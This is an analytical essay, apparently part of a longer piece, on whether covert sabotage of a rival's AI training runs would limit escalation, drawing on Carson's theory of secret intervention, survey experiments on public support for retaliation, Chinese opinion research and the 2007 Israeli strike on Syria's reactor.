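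The documents about motives are the best evidence for Carson's account. Winter-Levy singles out German records from the Spanish Civil War, which show Nazi officials tracking the Soviet Union's covert role and adjusting Germany's to avoid emboldening hawks in France and Britain. Hitler's government was careful about public opinion in other countries even though it had no voters to answer to.

Governments can also keep quiet for other reasons. Shulsky points out that a government shows its weakness if it complains about an intervention and then does little about it. It may also fear that the news would frighten a dovish public into opposing the war. Nitze's remark suggests that American officials worried more about an angry public than a frightened one, but a government that feared both would also have kept quiet.

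A bigger problem with using the score of 12 out of 16 to predict what secrecy will do is that Carson limits the theory to local wars that have not grown into large-scale conflict between major powers. His cases can show why leaders chose secrecy and whether they thought it was working, but not how often it fails, because a war in which it failed badly enough to cause such a conflict would not be in the sample.

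### What the critics say

Schuessler sees a tension in the first premise. The theory assumes a large war is so terrible that every major power wants to avoid it, but also so hard to avoid that leaders will fight in secret to prevent it. If everyone can see that a larger war would be a disaster, he asks, why would hawks have so much influence, and why would rivals find it so hard to understand each other?

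Carson answers that leaders can escalate without choosing to. Each side may retaliate for the last attack, expecting the exchange to stop there, until neither can back out. This is a good answer, because leaders can agree that a large war would be terrible and still take risks that lead to one. But it doesn't address Schuessler's second point, his suspicion that secret wars stay small because the stakes are moderate. The outside powers cared enough about Spain or Korea to intervene, but they could accept losing. He thinks the pattern would not hold in a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, where losing might seem worse than escalating.

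Dan Reiter argues in the same roundtable that secrecy depends on the size of the mission, since a state can hide a few squadrons of aircraft but not an army. After UN troops overran North Korea in October 1950, China could reverse the defeat only with a massive intervention, which had to be overt. Carson agrees that this is almost certainly true, but notes that governments can still deny large forces by calling them "volunteers".

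Reiter's point also makes it harder to tell how much secrecy itself limits escalation. Small missions are easier to hide and less provocative, so if covert interventions lead to less escalation than open ones, the reason may be that they do less harm. The best test would compare hidden and open operations of the same size, but there are few such pairs in the historical record. An attack on an AI program might be hidden without being small, because a saboteur could ruin months of work without leaving visible damage.

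Jessica Weeks doubts that elected leaders would find secrecy as attractive as Carson expects. A president who fights in secret appears to be doing nothing, which is politically risky when voters want firmness. If the operation leaks, the president may face a scandal for going around Congress, even if voters would have supported the intervention. She notes that Carson's book has only one significant case of a democracy intervening covertly without an open operation alongside it. That case is the American aid to Afghan fighters from 1980, when the US public was tired of war anyway.

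Carson concedes that he gave too little thought to how seeming inactive can hurt leaders. He suggests that they deal with this by combining a visible, restrained operation with a riskier hidden one, as Lyndon Johnson did in Vietnam and Laos. A president can also privately tell hawkish members of Congress about a covert cyber operation, to show that the government is doing more than it seems. That might calm a few legislators, but it also informs the people most likely to demand more. Carson has a stronger reply to Weeks's further suggestion that dictators may simply be more inclined to both risk and secrecy. He points out that Hitler, Leonid Brezhnev and Harry Truman all intervened covertly.

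The premise about public anger also has a critic in Christopher Preble, then at the libertarian Cato Institute, who thinks elites are often more hawkish than voters. In 2007 the Bush administration stopped hiding Iran's part in attacks on American troops in Iraq, and there was no great public demand for war with Iran. This is a fair counterexample, though it concerned Iranian support for militias, and Iranian pilots shooting down American planes might have caused more anger. Survey experiments are a better guide to how publics react than single episodes.

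### From a third country to the rival's own data centres

Carson applies his theory more narrowly than some people who use it. In the interview *Austin Carson* (E-International Relations, 2019), he says that it covers sustained covert campaigns by outside powers in a war that could plausibly grow into something larger, and that secrecy in peacetime covert action often has other causes. The theory therefore doesn't cover sabotaging a training run in peacetime. Such sabotage also differs from the Korean War, where Soviet and American pilots fought mostly over a third country, because the saboteur would be attacking inside the rival's own territory. Neither superpower's survival depended on who held Korea, but either side in an AI race may think that its survival depends on the result.

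Governments have kept quiet about hostile acts on or over their own soil, so the difference in territory matters less than one might expect. Carson mentions in passing, as examples of collusion, border clashes between China and the Soviet Union before 1969 and fights in Soviet airspace that began with secret American surveillance flights. However, those incidents did not threaten to decide the contest between the states involved, as an attack on a frontier AI program might be meant to do.

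The larger difficulty is that the stakes could make leaders themselves willing to escalate. The United States and China would still have strong reasons to keep a conflict limited, since a nuclear war could destroy whatever an AI lead was supposed to protect. But in Carson's account, leaders are cautious, and secrecy protects them from hawks who would push them to go further. A Chinese leader who believed that losing the race meant permanent subjection to the United States would not need hawks to push him. If intelligence officers told him that an American operation was crippling China's best chance of winning, he might retaliate even though the public didn't know about it. Schuessler's doubt about Taiwan applies at least as strongly here.

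Public anger, however, would probably be at least as strong as in Carson's cases, judging by Hu Xijin's response to a mere think-tank report. Secrecy would still reduce that public pressure. It would do less to reduce pressure from generals, intelligence chiefs and party leaders, who might know everything about the attack and whose support matters most to an autocrat.

Governments may also have less control over what stays secret than Truman had. Winter-Levy complains that Carson deals only briefly with commercial satellite images, smartphones and private investigators. He cites Bellingcat, a group of researchers who apparently identified the Russian agents sent to Britain to poison the former spy Sergei Skripal. British officials reportedly learned some of its findings only shortly before the public did. Tacit collusion is hard to keep up if the public learns of an operation almost as soon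 as the government does.

The premise that secrecy shows limited aims applies least well to attacks on AI programs. A rival government can't infer anything about the attacker's aims from an attack it doesn't detect. Complete secrecy is the best way to relieve public pressure, but secrecy can reassure the rival only if its government finds out about the attack and the public doesn't.

Even if the victim detects an attack, the attacker's secrecy might not reassure it. In Shulsky's explanation, hiding an intervention is a believable sign of restraint because it makes the intervention less effective. But sabotage usually succeeds by staying hidden, because the victim can't repair a fault it hasn't noticed. The attacker would hide whether its aims were modest or unlimited, so the victim learns little from the hiding. The victim also has nothing like the line on a map that American analysts could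 watch in Korea. Engineers who find interference in one training run won't know whether the intruder meant to stop there or has also reached other laboratories or military networks.

A victim could still decide to keep quiet. Syria largely did so after Israel bombed a reactor there in 2007, which suggests that a state can stay silent even about visible destruction on its own territory. But Carson himself points out that silence has a drawback. If a state expects its rival to keep quiet about an operation, the operation becomes safer and therefore more tempting. He calls this a moral hazard, the economist's term for taking more risks because someone else bears part of the loss.

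The benefit of secrecy could disappear if it leads a government to attack more often. Suppose an open strike on a data centre has a 10 per cent chance of starting a war and a covert attack has a 2 per cent chance. If secrecy leads the government to carry out six covert attacks, each with an independent 2 per cent risk, the chance that at least one starts a war is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11 per cent, slightly more than for the single open strike. The real probabilities are unknown, but writers who compare one covert attack with one open attack, rather than comparing whole campaigns, leave out the risk added by repeated attacks.

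### Sabotage in place of a preventive war

Sabotage could also keep the peace for a reason that does not depend on secrecy. The political scientist Peter Schram argues that a state can avoid a preventive war by "hassling" a rival, which means using low-level conflict to degrade the rival's growing power. Hassling eases the commitment problem because a threatened state that can slow its rival down has less to fear from the future, and so less reason to fight now.

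Suppose the threatened state rates its prospects out of 100. It rates letting the rival finish its AI project at 30 and a preventive war at 40, after counting the damage. If those are its only choices, it goes to war. If sabotage would slow the project enough to raise its prospects to 45, it chooses sabotage instead. This avoids war only if the rival also prefers a damaged project to a war, because otherwise it will fight back.

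With slightly different numbers, the option of sabotage leads to low-level conflict where there would have been peace. If letting the rival finish is worth 42 and war is worth 40, a state with only those two choices stays at peace. If it can also choose sabotage, worth 45, it attacks. If Burdette and Demelash are right that a preventive war over AI is unlikely, most AI sabotage would replace peace rather than war.

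To calm the attacker's fears, hassling also has to work well enough, and the attacker has to be able to see that it did. Leaders who sabotage a rival's training run but can't tell how much time they gained may remain as frightened as before. And because one delay doesn't stop the rival from rising, they may have to keep attacking for years, risking discovery each time.

Carson's and Schram's arguments conflict over how much damage sabotage should do. Hassling gives the attacker a reason not to go to war, and secrecy makes it easier for the victim to tolerate hassling. But to make a preventive war unnecessary, sabotage must take away a large part of what the rival hoped to gain from AI. The more it takes away, the harder it is for the rival to believe that the attacker's aims are limited.

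## Does public pressure push leaders to retaliate?

Carson's premise that public knowledge strengthens hawks assumes that people who learn of an attack want to retaliate, that a leader who refuses suffers politically, and that the leader therefore escalates. If people are indifferent to the attack, or if leaders can disappoint angry voters without much political harm, hiding the attack prevents little escalation. Political scientists have tested most of these assumptions, though mostly on Americans and with attacks on power plants, trains and soldiers rather than AI programs.

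### What people want after an attack

Much of the evidence comes from survey experiments. Researchers write several versions of a story about an attack, show each version to a different group, and ask everyone how their country should respond. Because people are assigned to groups at random, differences in the groups' answers should come from differences between the stories.

Slides by the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider for the research company NSI (2018) set out a typical design. Its nine scenarios all describe an attack on an American power plant, each combining one of three weapons (cyber, conventional or nuclear) with one of three results (economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout). The design tests whether the weapon or the harm matters more to people when they decide whether to support air strikes in return. According to Hedgecock and Sukin's *Responding to Uncertainty* (2023),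 Sarah Kreps and Schneider found in 2019 that the public is less likely to support retaliation for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects.

This supports Stokes's guess about cyberattacks on an AGI project, but it doesn't show whether cyberattacks provoke less retaliation because they are hidden or because they usually kill nobody. Later experiments varied these two features separately.

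*Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (Shandler, Gross and colleagues, 2021) tested how deaths in an attack affect public support for retaliation. The experiment involved 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel. Apart from a control group that saw no report, participants watched realistic television news reports, made for the study, about terrorist attacks on a railway. In the lethal version, a train derailed, killing seven passengers. In the non-lethal version, the attackers stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. Some viewers were told that the attackers had used computers, and others that they had used conventional means. All participants then rated their support for retaliatory cyber or missile strikes on a scale from 1 to 6.

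Support for retaliation was about 0.4 points lower after the non-lethal cyberattack than after the lethal conventional attack. When a cyberattack killed people, viewers wanted retaliation as much as they did after a conventional attack. The 0.4-point gap came mainly from the British and Israeli samples, and the Americans' answers hardly varied. The 607 Americans were split into five groups of about 120, so the researchers could easily have missed a small difference. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that Americans will stay calm as long as nobody dies.

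Surprisingly, people in the control group, who had seen no report, supported strikes as strongly as those who had watched the lethal conventional attack. A follow-up with 737 people showed that they had imagined an attack with many deaths. A leak that revealed only that a foreign power had attacked an AI program might have the same effect, because people would imagine the missing details.

Shandler and colleagues also found that anger explained much of the demand for retaliation, while anxiety and a sense of threat did not. The reports of cyberattacks did not identify the attacker, so people can become angry enough to want strikes before they know who attacked.

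Hedgecock and Sukin varied more features: whether an attack was cyber or physical, how much damage it did, how long the victim took to identify the attacker, and how sure the government was of the attacker's identity. They treat the last two together as the attack's covertness, which had the largest effect. People were less willing to retaliate when attribution was slow or uncertain, whether the attack was physical or cyber. On this evidence, cyberattacks provoke less anger largely because they tend to be covert, and a physical attack that was equally hard to trace would also provoke less.

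Hedgecock and Sukin found no effect of an attack's scale, which conflicts with other work. Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, asked Americans to judge cyberattacks whose features varied at random. People generally wanted to answer a cyberattack with a cyberattack, but supported harsher retaliation as deaths and economic damage rose. Since deaths also mattered in the railway experiment, it is safer to assume that the public responds to harm, at least when the harm is large or lethal.

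Doubt about the culprit matters in other studies too. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024) showed 2,025 Americans pairs of options and asked which they preferred. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) gives an example in which intelligence agencies are 70 per cent sure that China carried out one attack and 40 per cent sure that Britain carried out another. Support for retaliation fell as certainty fell, but respondents gave rivals less benefit of the doubt than they gave allies. China would therefore gain less from American uncertainty than the average result suggests.

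These experiments test what people want when they know about an attack but can't be sure who did it, or learn the answer late. They don't test secrecy in Carson's sense, because the researchers told every participant that an attack had happened. Covertness may therefore reduce public anger even after an attack becomes known, which would help a state considering sabotage. This also means that public ignorance may matter less than Carson's argument implies.

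Polling after a real intrusion gave similar results. Shortly after the SolarWinds hack was discovered in December 2020, researchers asked 2,500 Americans how they wanted their government to respond. According to The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack*, 42 per cent wanted offensive retaliation, by computer or by physical force, and about the same share preferred sanctions. More than two-thirds wanted offensive retaliation in a hypothetical case where Russian-sponsored intruders stole personal data in person. The comparison is loose because the two operations differed in more than method, but the gap is large.

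In the poll, 39 per cent of those who had seen at least some news about the hack favoured a cyberattack in return, compared with 27 per cent of those who knew little. That fits the idea that publicity strengthens hawks, though people who follow such news may have been more hawkish to begin with. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) reports even milder views among other Americans, in a survey of 800 people based on a cyber crisis game. About 52 per cent chose to de-escalate, 30 per cent wanted a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and only 18 per cent wanted an offensive response.

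### The price of backing down

Angry voters can push a leader to retaliate only if ignoring them would hurt the leader politically. Political scientists usually discuss this in terms of audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for backing down in public. In 1994, James Fearon made the idea central to the study of crises. If a president publicly threatens force, retreating will be politically damaging, and because the adversary knows this, the threat is easier to believe. The logic resembles a game of chicken in which one driver throws away the steering wheel, leaving the other to swerve.

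*The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) examined crises since 1945, including the Suez crisis, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any evidence of audience costs, the domestic penalties leaders face for failing to carry out a threat. It found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for this. Leaders rarely make threats that leave them no way out. They warn of unspecified "grave consequences" and can later say that the opponent's action was not the kind they meant. Voters care more about whether a policy is sensible than whether it matches an earlier statement, and they care about national honour even when the leader has threatened nothing. The authoritarian governments being threatened also do not see democratic politics in the way the theory requires.

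Snyder and Borghard's criticism weakens Carson's premise less than it seems to, because they define an audience cost narrowly, as the penalty for failing to carry out a public threat. Carson's premise requires only that leaders be penalized for looking weak after an attack, and Snyder and Borghard accept that leaders may be penalized for weak policies when the public is hawkish. They found audience costs in only a few cases, and in those the public had been hawkish before the leader threatened anything. After an attack on an AI program, the public's existing view of the rival is therefore probably more important than what the president has promised.

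The public does not always punish leaders who fail to carry out their threats. The political scientist Albert Wolf contrasts Barack Obama with Ehud Olmert, the Israeli prime minister. The American public largely approved when Obama did not enforce his "red line" against chemical weapons in Syria, but Wolf thinks audience costs played a critical part in the fall of Olmert's government after it failed to carry out its threats in the 2006 war in Lebanon. Olmert was already fighting a war, and the public may find it harder to forgive a leader for retreating from a war than for declining to start one.

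Even a leader under heavy pressure to retaliate can sometimes satisfy the public with a limited response. In Shandler (2026), *Cyber Conflict & Domestic Audience Costs*, participants judged an American president who had used either cyber or conventional force in a crisis. They considered even a brief cyberattack with little practical effect forceful enough to fulfill a threat. A leader could therefore answer the sabotage of a training run with a conspicuous but harmless intrusion and then stop.

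If Shandler is right, public anger predicts escalation poorly, because voters want to see their government act and do not much mind how. But the experiment measures only how the leader's own public reacts. A gesture that calms voters could still alarm the rival government if its engineers find the intrusion and take it for preparation for something worse.

### Chinese opinion

China's leaders do not face competitive elections, but Chinese citizens still judge how they handle crises. Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, ran two survey experiments in China about territorial and maritime disputes. One used a hypothetical crisis, and the other reminded people of selected recent events. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when their government had explicitly threatened force. But they approved of bluster, which is making vague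 threats and not acting on them.

Li and Chen (2018) surveyed 5,375 Chinese adults and also found substantial disapproval of the government when it made empty threats, because people worried about damage to China's international reputation. Together these results suggest that Beijing could loudly denounce sabotage without being forced into a war, as long as it did not promise a particular military response.

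Chinese leaders also have ways to justify restraint to the public. In *Can China Back Down*, Quek and Johnston (2018) described a hypothetical conflict with Japan to survey respondents in China in 2015 and tested several ways the government could explain a concession. Public belligerence fell when the government threatened economic sanctions instead of force, appealed to China's identity as a peaceful country, accepted United Nations mediation, or stressed what a war would cost the economy. According to a summary by PoliSciData, Weiss and Dafoe found that approval rose when the government linked restraint now with success later, or recalled the injustices China had suffered at foreign hands.

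Some of these arguments would work better than others after an attack on an AI project. A government could plausibly say that the best revenge is to finish the model, which presents restraint as a way to succeed later. Mediation would be awkward because China would have to show outsiders what happened inside one of its most sensitive laboratories. Quek and Johnston also found that American military threats may backfire by making the Chinese public more hostile. If Washington carried out a covert attack and then openly threatened to bomb the next data centre, Chinese leaders might find it harder to use any of these arguments.

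Both sets of experiments concern approval in territorial disputes, and neither shows that an unpopular decision would threaten a Chinese leader's position. Respondents in an authoritarian state may also hide some of their disapproval from pollsters. The results are still a better guide than Hu Xijin's threats, because they come from ordinary citizens and compare their reactions to different statements the government might make.

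Chinese leaders also have more influence than American ones over what the public hears. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* describes how Beijing uses public opinion to gain leverage in diplomacy. The Communist Party has many ways to control opinion, yet it often tells foreign governments that popular nationalism limits how far it can compromise. A victim that wanted to appear unable to back down might therefore publicise sabotage that it could have hidden.

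Leaders can stir up public anger to signal resolve. In *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, experts from several Indo-Pacific countries considered a crisis before and after Beijing issued a public threat, encouraged online outrage and allowed street demonstrations. Afterwards, they thought China was more likely to use force and less likely to back down. But the policies they favoured generally shifted against Beijing's interests, so leaders who stir up the public may frighten their rivals without getting concessions.

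### When officials are the hawks

Hiding an attack from the public does not prevent retaliation if the people who know about it want to retaliate anyway. Suppose that, regardless of public opinion, a government would retaliate for 30 out of 100 attacks and would not retaliate for another 60. Public pressure could change its response only to the other ten, so hiding the attacks from the public could prevent at most ten retaliations.

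The best experimental evidence on people trained to use force comes from *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock 2026), which surveyed 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, most of whom would soon be officers. The cadets read about an attack near the Somali coast that killed or wounded four American soldiers and eight civilians. The scenario varied the attacker (the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no stated sponsor) and the method (a cyberattack or armed force). Each cadet then chose a response, from doing nothing to a physical attack on a state.

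Among cadets who read about a cyberattack, 40.7 per cent chose to escalate, compared with 5.0 per cent of those who read about an armed attack. Much of this difference, which seems to contradict the surveys of the public, comes from how Sukin and Hedgecock count escalation. They call a response escalatory if it moves from cyber to physical means, or from targeting the insurgents to targeting their state sponsor. Bombing the attacker therefore counted as escalation after a cyberattack but not after a bombing. After an armed attack by the Iranian army, none of the available responses counted as escalation.

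Sukin and Hedgecock checked whether the list of options alone could explain the result. After a cyberattack by Iranian-sponsored insurgents, 54 per cent of cadets chose to escalate. Random choice would have produced 43 per cent, so the difference is much smaller than the headline figures suggest. The cadets were also careful about whom they attacked. When the Iranian army was responsible, 27 per cent wanted a physical attack on Iran, compared with 7 per cent when the attackers were insurgents with known ties to Iran. Sukin and Hedgecock conclude that deniability makes escalation more likely but less intense.

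Most of the cadets favoured a military response, cyber or physical, in every version of the story, although no voters were pressing them to act. Their written reasons may matter more than their choices. They wrote about deterring further attacks without starting a larger war, and few mentioned how others would judge the United States. Cadets do not make national policy, and the study cites research finding that they are more hawkish than civilians. But intelligence chiefs and generals who found sabotage in an AI training run might reason the same way.

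Politicians can also be more hawkish than voters. After the SolarWinds hack, leading figures in both American parties called for retaliation, and Senator Mitt Romney described the hack as an "invasion", while most of the public preferred sanctions or something milder. In that situation public opinion restrains leaders, and secrecy removes that restraint because officials can order a hidden counterattack without persuading the public that it is wise.

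Leaders have also used secrecy to get around a public that did not want to fight, as in Vietnam. In Goddard's roundtable, Schuessler suggests that this is compatible with Carson's account if the public is too dovish in peacetime and too hawkish in wartime, as older writers such as George Kennan thought. Sabotage of an AI program would probably begin in peacetime, when on this view the public is more likely to hold leaders back.

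*Red Kraken*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes an exercise that might have shown how American politicians respond to cyberattacks. On 21 July 2026, members of two House committees played the US government in a crisis over Taiwan set in 2027. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented operations played the Chinese government. Each side distributed tokens over ten possible targets, such as ports, railways and logistics software. The agent disrupted West Coast ports for three to five days and then moved on to systems that the Americans had left exposed.

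The members decided only what to defend, so the exercise provides no evidence about willingness to retaliate. CSIS recommends that future games vary the risk of escalation and the cooperation of private companies. A game that also let members of Congress choose whether to retaliate secretly, openly or not at all would fill a gap, since most of the experiments concern voters or soldiers.

### A company's loss or an attack on the nation?

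Private companies usually own the frontier training runs in the United States, but Leal and Musgrave's results suggest that this alone would not make Americans treat the sabotage of one as the company's problem. According to Inkstick's *Ladder Theory Part II*, their respondents cared more that an attack had happened than whether the target was a business, a hospital or the military. They also thought that billions of dollars of economic damage deserved the same retaliation as several deaths. A ruined training run could be expensive enough to count as serious harm by that standard.

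Respondents in an experiment learn the size of the damage from the researchers, but the public would have trouble judging what it had lost in a sabotaged training run, because the model is not yet in use and nobody knows how good it would have been. Only 48 per cent of people polled had seen "some" or "a lot" of news about the SolarWinds hack, even though it reached the Pentagon, the Treasury and nuclear laboratories. A six-month delay to a model would probably attract less attention, and people who fear advanced AI might welcome it.

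An open strike on a data centre would be different even if the same company owned it. It would leave ruins that people could see in pictures, and it might kill workers and cut off services that customers use every day. The experiments on lethal attacks suggest that Americans would then want retaliation whoever owned the building.

China's leadership has made it harder to describe such a loss as private. According to CSIS, a July 2026 speech by Xi Jinping cast Beijing as the leader of a new global AI order. If a foreign government wrecked the country's most advanced training run, many Chinese people would probably see an attack on a national ambition, even if the laboratory was private. Much would depend on who spoke first in either country, since a company reporting a technical fault would prepare the public for a very different response than a president announcing an act of aggression.

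## Why an attacked government may hide the attack

A government that discovers sabotage in one of its AI projects can say nothing, or it can announce a failure and blame a technical fault. It can also complain to the attacker in private or accuse it in public.

If the victim says nothing, the attacker may not learn whether the sabotage worked. Blaming an accident explains a delay that outsiders can already see, but it makes the victim look incompetent and loses credibility if an engineer contradicts it. A private protest lets the victim demand that the attacks stop without stirring up its own public, though it reveals to the attacker that the victim has found the intrusion. A public accusation can win sympathy and perhaps sanctions, but it also leads people to ask what the victim will do next.

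### Six reasons to keep quiet

In Carson's theory, leaders stay silent about an attack because they don't want their own public to push them into retaliating. They could also have at least five other motives for silence.

| Reason for silence | Who must not find out | What could end the silence |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding pressure to retaliate | The public and hawkish politicians | Tempers cool, or someone else reveals the attack |
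| Hiding weakness | Other rivals and the public | The victim repairs its defences |
| Hiding the program itself | Foreign governments and inspectors | The program becomes known anyway |
| Protecting intelligence sources | The attacker | The source stops being useful |
| Keeping investors and staff | Funders, customers and engineers | The project recovers |
| Gaining time to trace the intruder | The attacker | The investigation ends |

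A government that accuses an attacker needs evidence, and good evidence often reveals how the government got it, for instance from an agent inside the attacker's intelligence service. News that a foreign service had been inside an AI company's systems for months might also drive away the investors the company depends on and engineers who could easily find work elsewhere. Customers might not trust a model after someone had tampered with its training.

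Only the first motive implies that the victim wants to keep the conflict small. A government quietly tracing an intruder may intend to retaliate as soon as it is sure who is responsible. An attacker therefore can't conclude from the victim's silence that the victim has decided to tolerate the attack.

### Israel's strike on a Syrian reactor

In September 2007 Israel bombed a nuclear reactor in Syria, having planned the attack on the expectation that Syria would probably want to hide it. *The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012) reconstructs the decision from interviews with about two dozen Israeli and American officials. In March 2007 agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, copied photographs from the computer of Syria's atomic energy chief while he was in Vienna. The photographs showed a plutonium reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help at Al Kibar, in the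 desert near the Euphrates.

The Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb a building in Syria. American intelligence agencies were certain that it was a reactor, but they had found no plant for extracting plutonium and no work on a warhead, so they had "low confidence" that it belonged to a weapons program. Bush proposed an ultimatum instead, with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council overseeing the reactor's dismantling. Olmert feared that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would stall until the reactor was running, when bombing it could contaminate the nearby river. Bush's plan would also have made the reactor public, which Israel's planners wanted to avoid.

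Israeli officials believed that Assad was less likely to retaliate for the 2007 strike on Syria's reactor if it drew little attention. Psychologists who had profiled him for the Israeli army advised against claiming credit, so that he would have what security officials called a "zone of denial". Assad had his own reason to keep the attack quiet, because he had hidden the reactor from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, in breach of Syria's obligations. He had also stayed out of Israel's war with Hezbollah, his Lebanese ally, the year before. Israel therefore chose a narrow air strike over a larger one. According to PBS's *Israeli military confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site in 2007*, the briefing before the mission included an instruction that nobody should attribute the operation to Israel.

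The planners relied on silence but also prepared for war. Ynet's *Israel confirms attacking Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007* describes how the army did so that summer through small exercises, to avoid alarming Damascus. Ehud Barak, the defence minister, wanted more time to prepare. Then an American journalist asked the Israeli embassy in Washington whether Israel knew of a Syrian military reactor. A published story would have warned Assad, so the cabinet could no longer wait. Shortly after midnight on 6 September, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the building. According to Makovsky, the strike killed between ten and about three dozen workers.

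Syria publicly accused Israel of an incursion but hid what the raid had destroyed. Zisser (2008) notes in *An Israeli Watershed* that the first report came from Damascus, where the state news agency announced that air defences had driven off Israeli planes, which had dropped some munitions on empty land. The foreign minister later denied that the planes had attacked any target. On 1 October Assad told the BBC that they had hit an unused military building, and that Syria had the right to respond, though not necessarily bomb for bomb.

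Meanwhile, workers were removing the evidence, as the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) describes. They covered the ruins with tarpaulins and did much of the work at night. On 10 October they blew up what was left of the building. By late October they had buried the debris, and they then put up a new metal building on top. Inspectors were there for a single day in June 2008 and found particles of man-made uranium, which Syria blamed on Israeli bombs.

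Israel helped protect Assad's story by asking Egypt and Jordan to say nothing, and Olmert flew to Moscow to brief the Russians. Even so, the opposition leader, Benjamin Netanyahu, confirmed the raid on television on 19 September, and fuel tanks with Hebrew writing turned up in Turkey. But no government had officially said what the target was.

Within the American government, Vice-President Dick Cheney wanted to expose North Korea's part in the project, while Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, wanted to protect nuclear talks with North Korea and respect Israel's request for silence. Rice prevailed until 24 April 2008, when officials briefed Congress and the press. One of them said that if the news had come out earlier, Syria would have felt "great pressure to retaliate", and that this risk had now receded. The administration also hoped the disclosure would put pressure on North Korea,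 Iran and Syria. The Washington Times' *Nuclear disclosure* (2008) adds that Congress had been pressing for the information. Assad still insisted that Israel had bombed an empty military site, and he did not retaliate.

Israel admitted the strike on 21 March 2018. *What Happened to Israel's Policy of Ambiguity vis-à-vis Syria?*, an essay from the Israeli research institute INSS, says the decision came through the military censor, who was finding it hard to defend the publication ban before Israel's High Court. A ministerial committee had also cleared Olmert's memoirs. The essay recommends that the cabinet make such decisions in future, because an enemy might treat an admission as a challenge.

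Assad's denials protected his reputation, and concealment after the bombing also helped keep inspectors away from what remained of the nuclear project once the reactor was destroyed. After his fall in late 2024, Syria's new rulers began to cooperate with the IAEA, and in July 2026 they disclosed nuclear material to it. The agency's investigation uncovered about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, mostly reactor fuel (Murphy, 2026, *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*). Two Israeli officials told Axios that Assad's government had stored material from the reactor project at a place called Site 99 (*UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time*, 2026).

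### Was it silence or weakness?

The records and interviews leave little doubt that Israeli and American officials believed something like Carson's theory. It is harder to show that they were right, because Assad had good reasons not to fight whether or not the attack stayed secret.

Zisser thinks Assad was afraid of a war he would lose, and that the raid exposed his year of threats as a bluff. No Arab government supported him. *Syria still weighs retaliation for Israeli raid*, a Christian Science Monitor report from Damascus a month later, found officials and analysts who accepted that Syria's army was no match for Israel's and talked of guerrilla war if Israel struck again. Assad told the BBC that a military response would serve Israel's agenda. These reasons not to retaliate would have applied even if Israel had announced the raid. Iraq, already at war with Iran, did not strike back in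 1981 either, although Israel announced that it had bombed the Osirak reactor.

Michael Hayden, who ran the CIA in 2007, has said that his analysts expected all-out war if the United States bombed Al Kibar. Ynet reports that he later admitted they were wrong and that the Mossad's chief, Meir Dagan, had correctly expected restraint from Syria. Dagan's forecast is better evidence than an after-the-fact explanation. But he was urging the Americans to bomb the reactor, so he may have believed that Assad would show restraint no matter who attacked.

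Witnesses also disagree about public opinion in Syria. Andrew Tabler, an American researcher who was in Damascus at the time, told Makovsky that people believed the government's story. A former Syrian information minister told The Christian Science Monitor that people were very angry about the Israeli violation and wanted their government to act. He may have been exaggerating to make a threat. If he was right, hiding the reactor did not remove public pressure, and Assad resisted it.

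The American disclosure in 2008 is weak evidence about whether publicity forces retaliation, because it came more than seven months after the strike, Israel had still admitted nothing, and Assad could keep denying that there had been a reactor. Israel's own admission in 2018 is also weak evidence, because Syria had by then been in a civil war for seven years. INSS judges that Assad held back after Israel's later air strikes in Syria mainly because he feared fighting Israel during the civil war, though Israel's silence about the strikes made restraint easier.

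The most plausible reading of the 2007 raid is similarly that silence made it easier for a weak leader to do what he already wanted. The raid is much weaker evidence of how a victim such as China, which could hit back hard, would behave. An isolated raid also falls outside the limits Carson set for his theory in the E-International Relations interview.

### A game of speaking or staying silent

Suppose an attack has succeeded and both governments know who did it, but their publics don't know it happened. Each government decides whether to reveal the attack without knowing what the other will do, and if either reveals it, everyone finds out.

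Publicity costs the attacker 4 points, mainly through the risk of retaliation. It costs the victim 5, because its leaders must now retaliate or look weak. Speaking also has benefits. The attacker gains 2 by claiming the attack, which may deter others, and the victim gains 3 in sympathy and foreign support by making an accusation. A victim that stays silent while someone else reveals the attack loses another 2 for having hidden it. The numbers are invented, but they give these results:

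| | Victim stays silent | Victim accuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker stays silent** | Attacker 0, victim 0 | Attacker −4, victim −2 |
| **Attacker claims the attack** | Attacker −2, victim −7 | Attacker −2, victim −2 |

Mutual silence is stable because a government that breaks it alone lowers its payoff from 0 to −2. Speaking is also stable if both governments do it. A victim that expects the attacker to boast would rather accuse it, for a payoff of −2, than stay silent and be embarrassed, for a payoff of −7. An attacker that expects an accusation does better to claim the attack. Each government's choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. Israel's refusal to take credit gave Assad a reason to expect that his version would go unchallenged.

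A third party, such as an ally, a newspaper or a satellite company, may also reveal the attack. If it does so with probability *t* and both governments stay silent, the victim's expected result is −7*t*. Accusing the attacker at once gives the victim −2, so silence is better only if *t* is below 2/7, or about 29 per cent. The attacker can tolerate a chance of up to 50 per cent, because exposure gives it −4 and claiming the attack gives it −2. With these numbers, a 40 per cent chance of exposure is enough to make the victim speak before any leak occurs, and the attacker, expecting this, claims the attack too.

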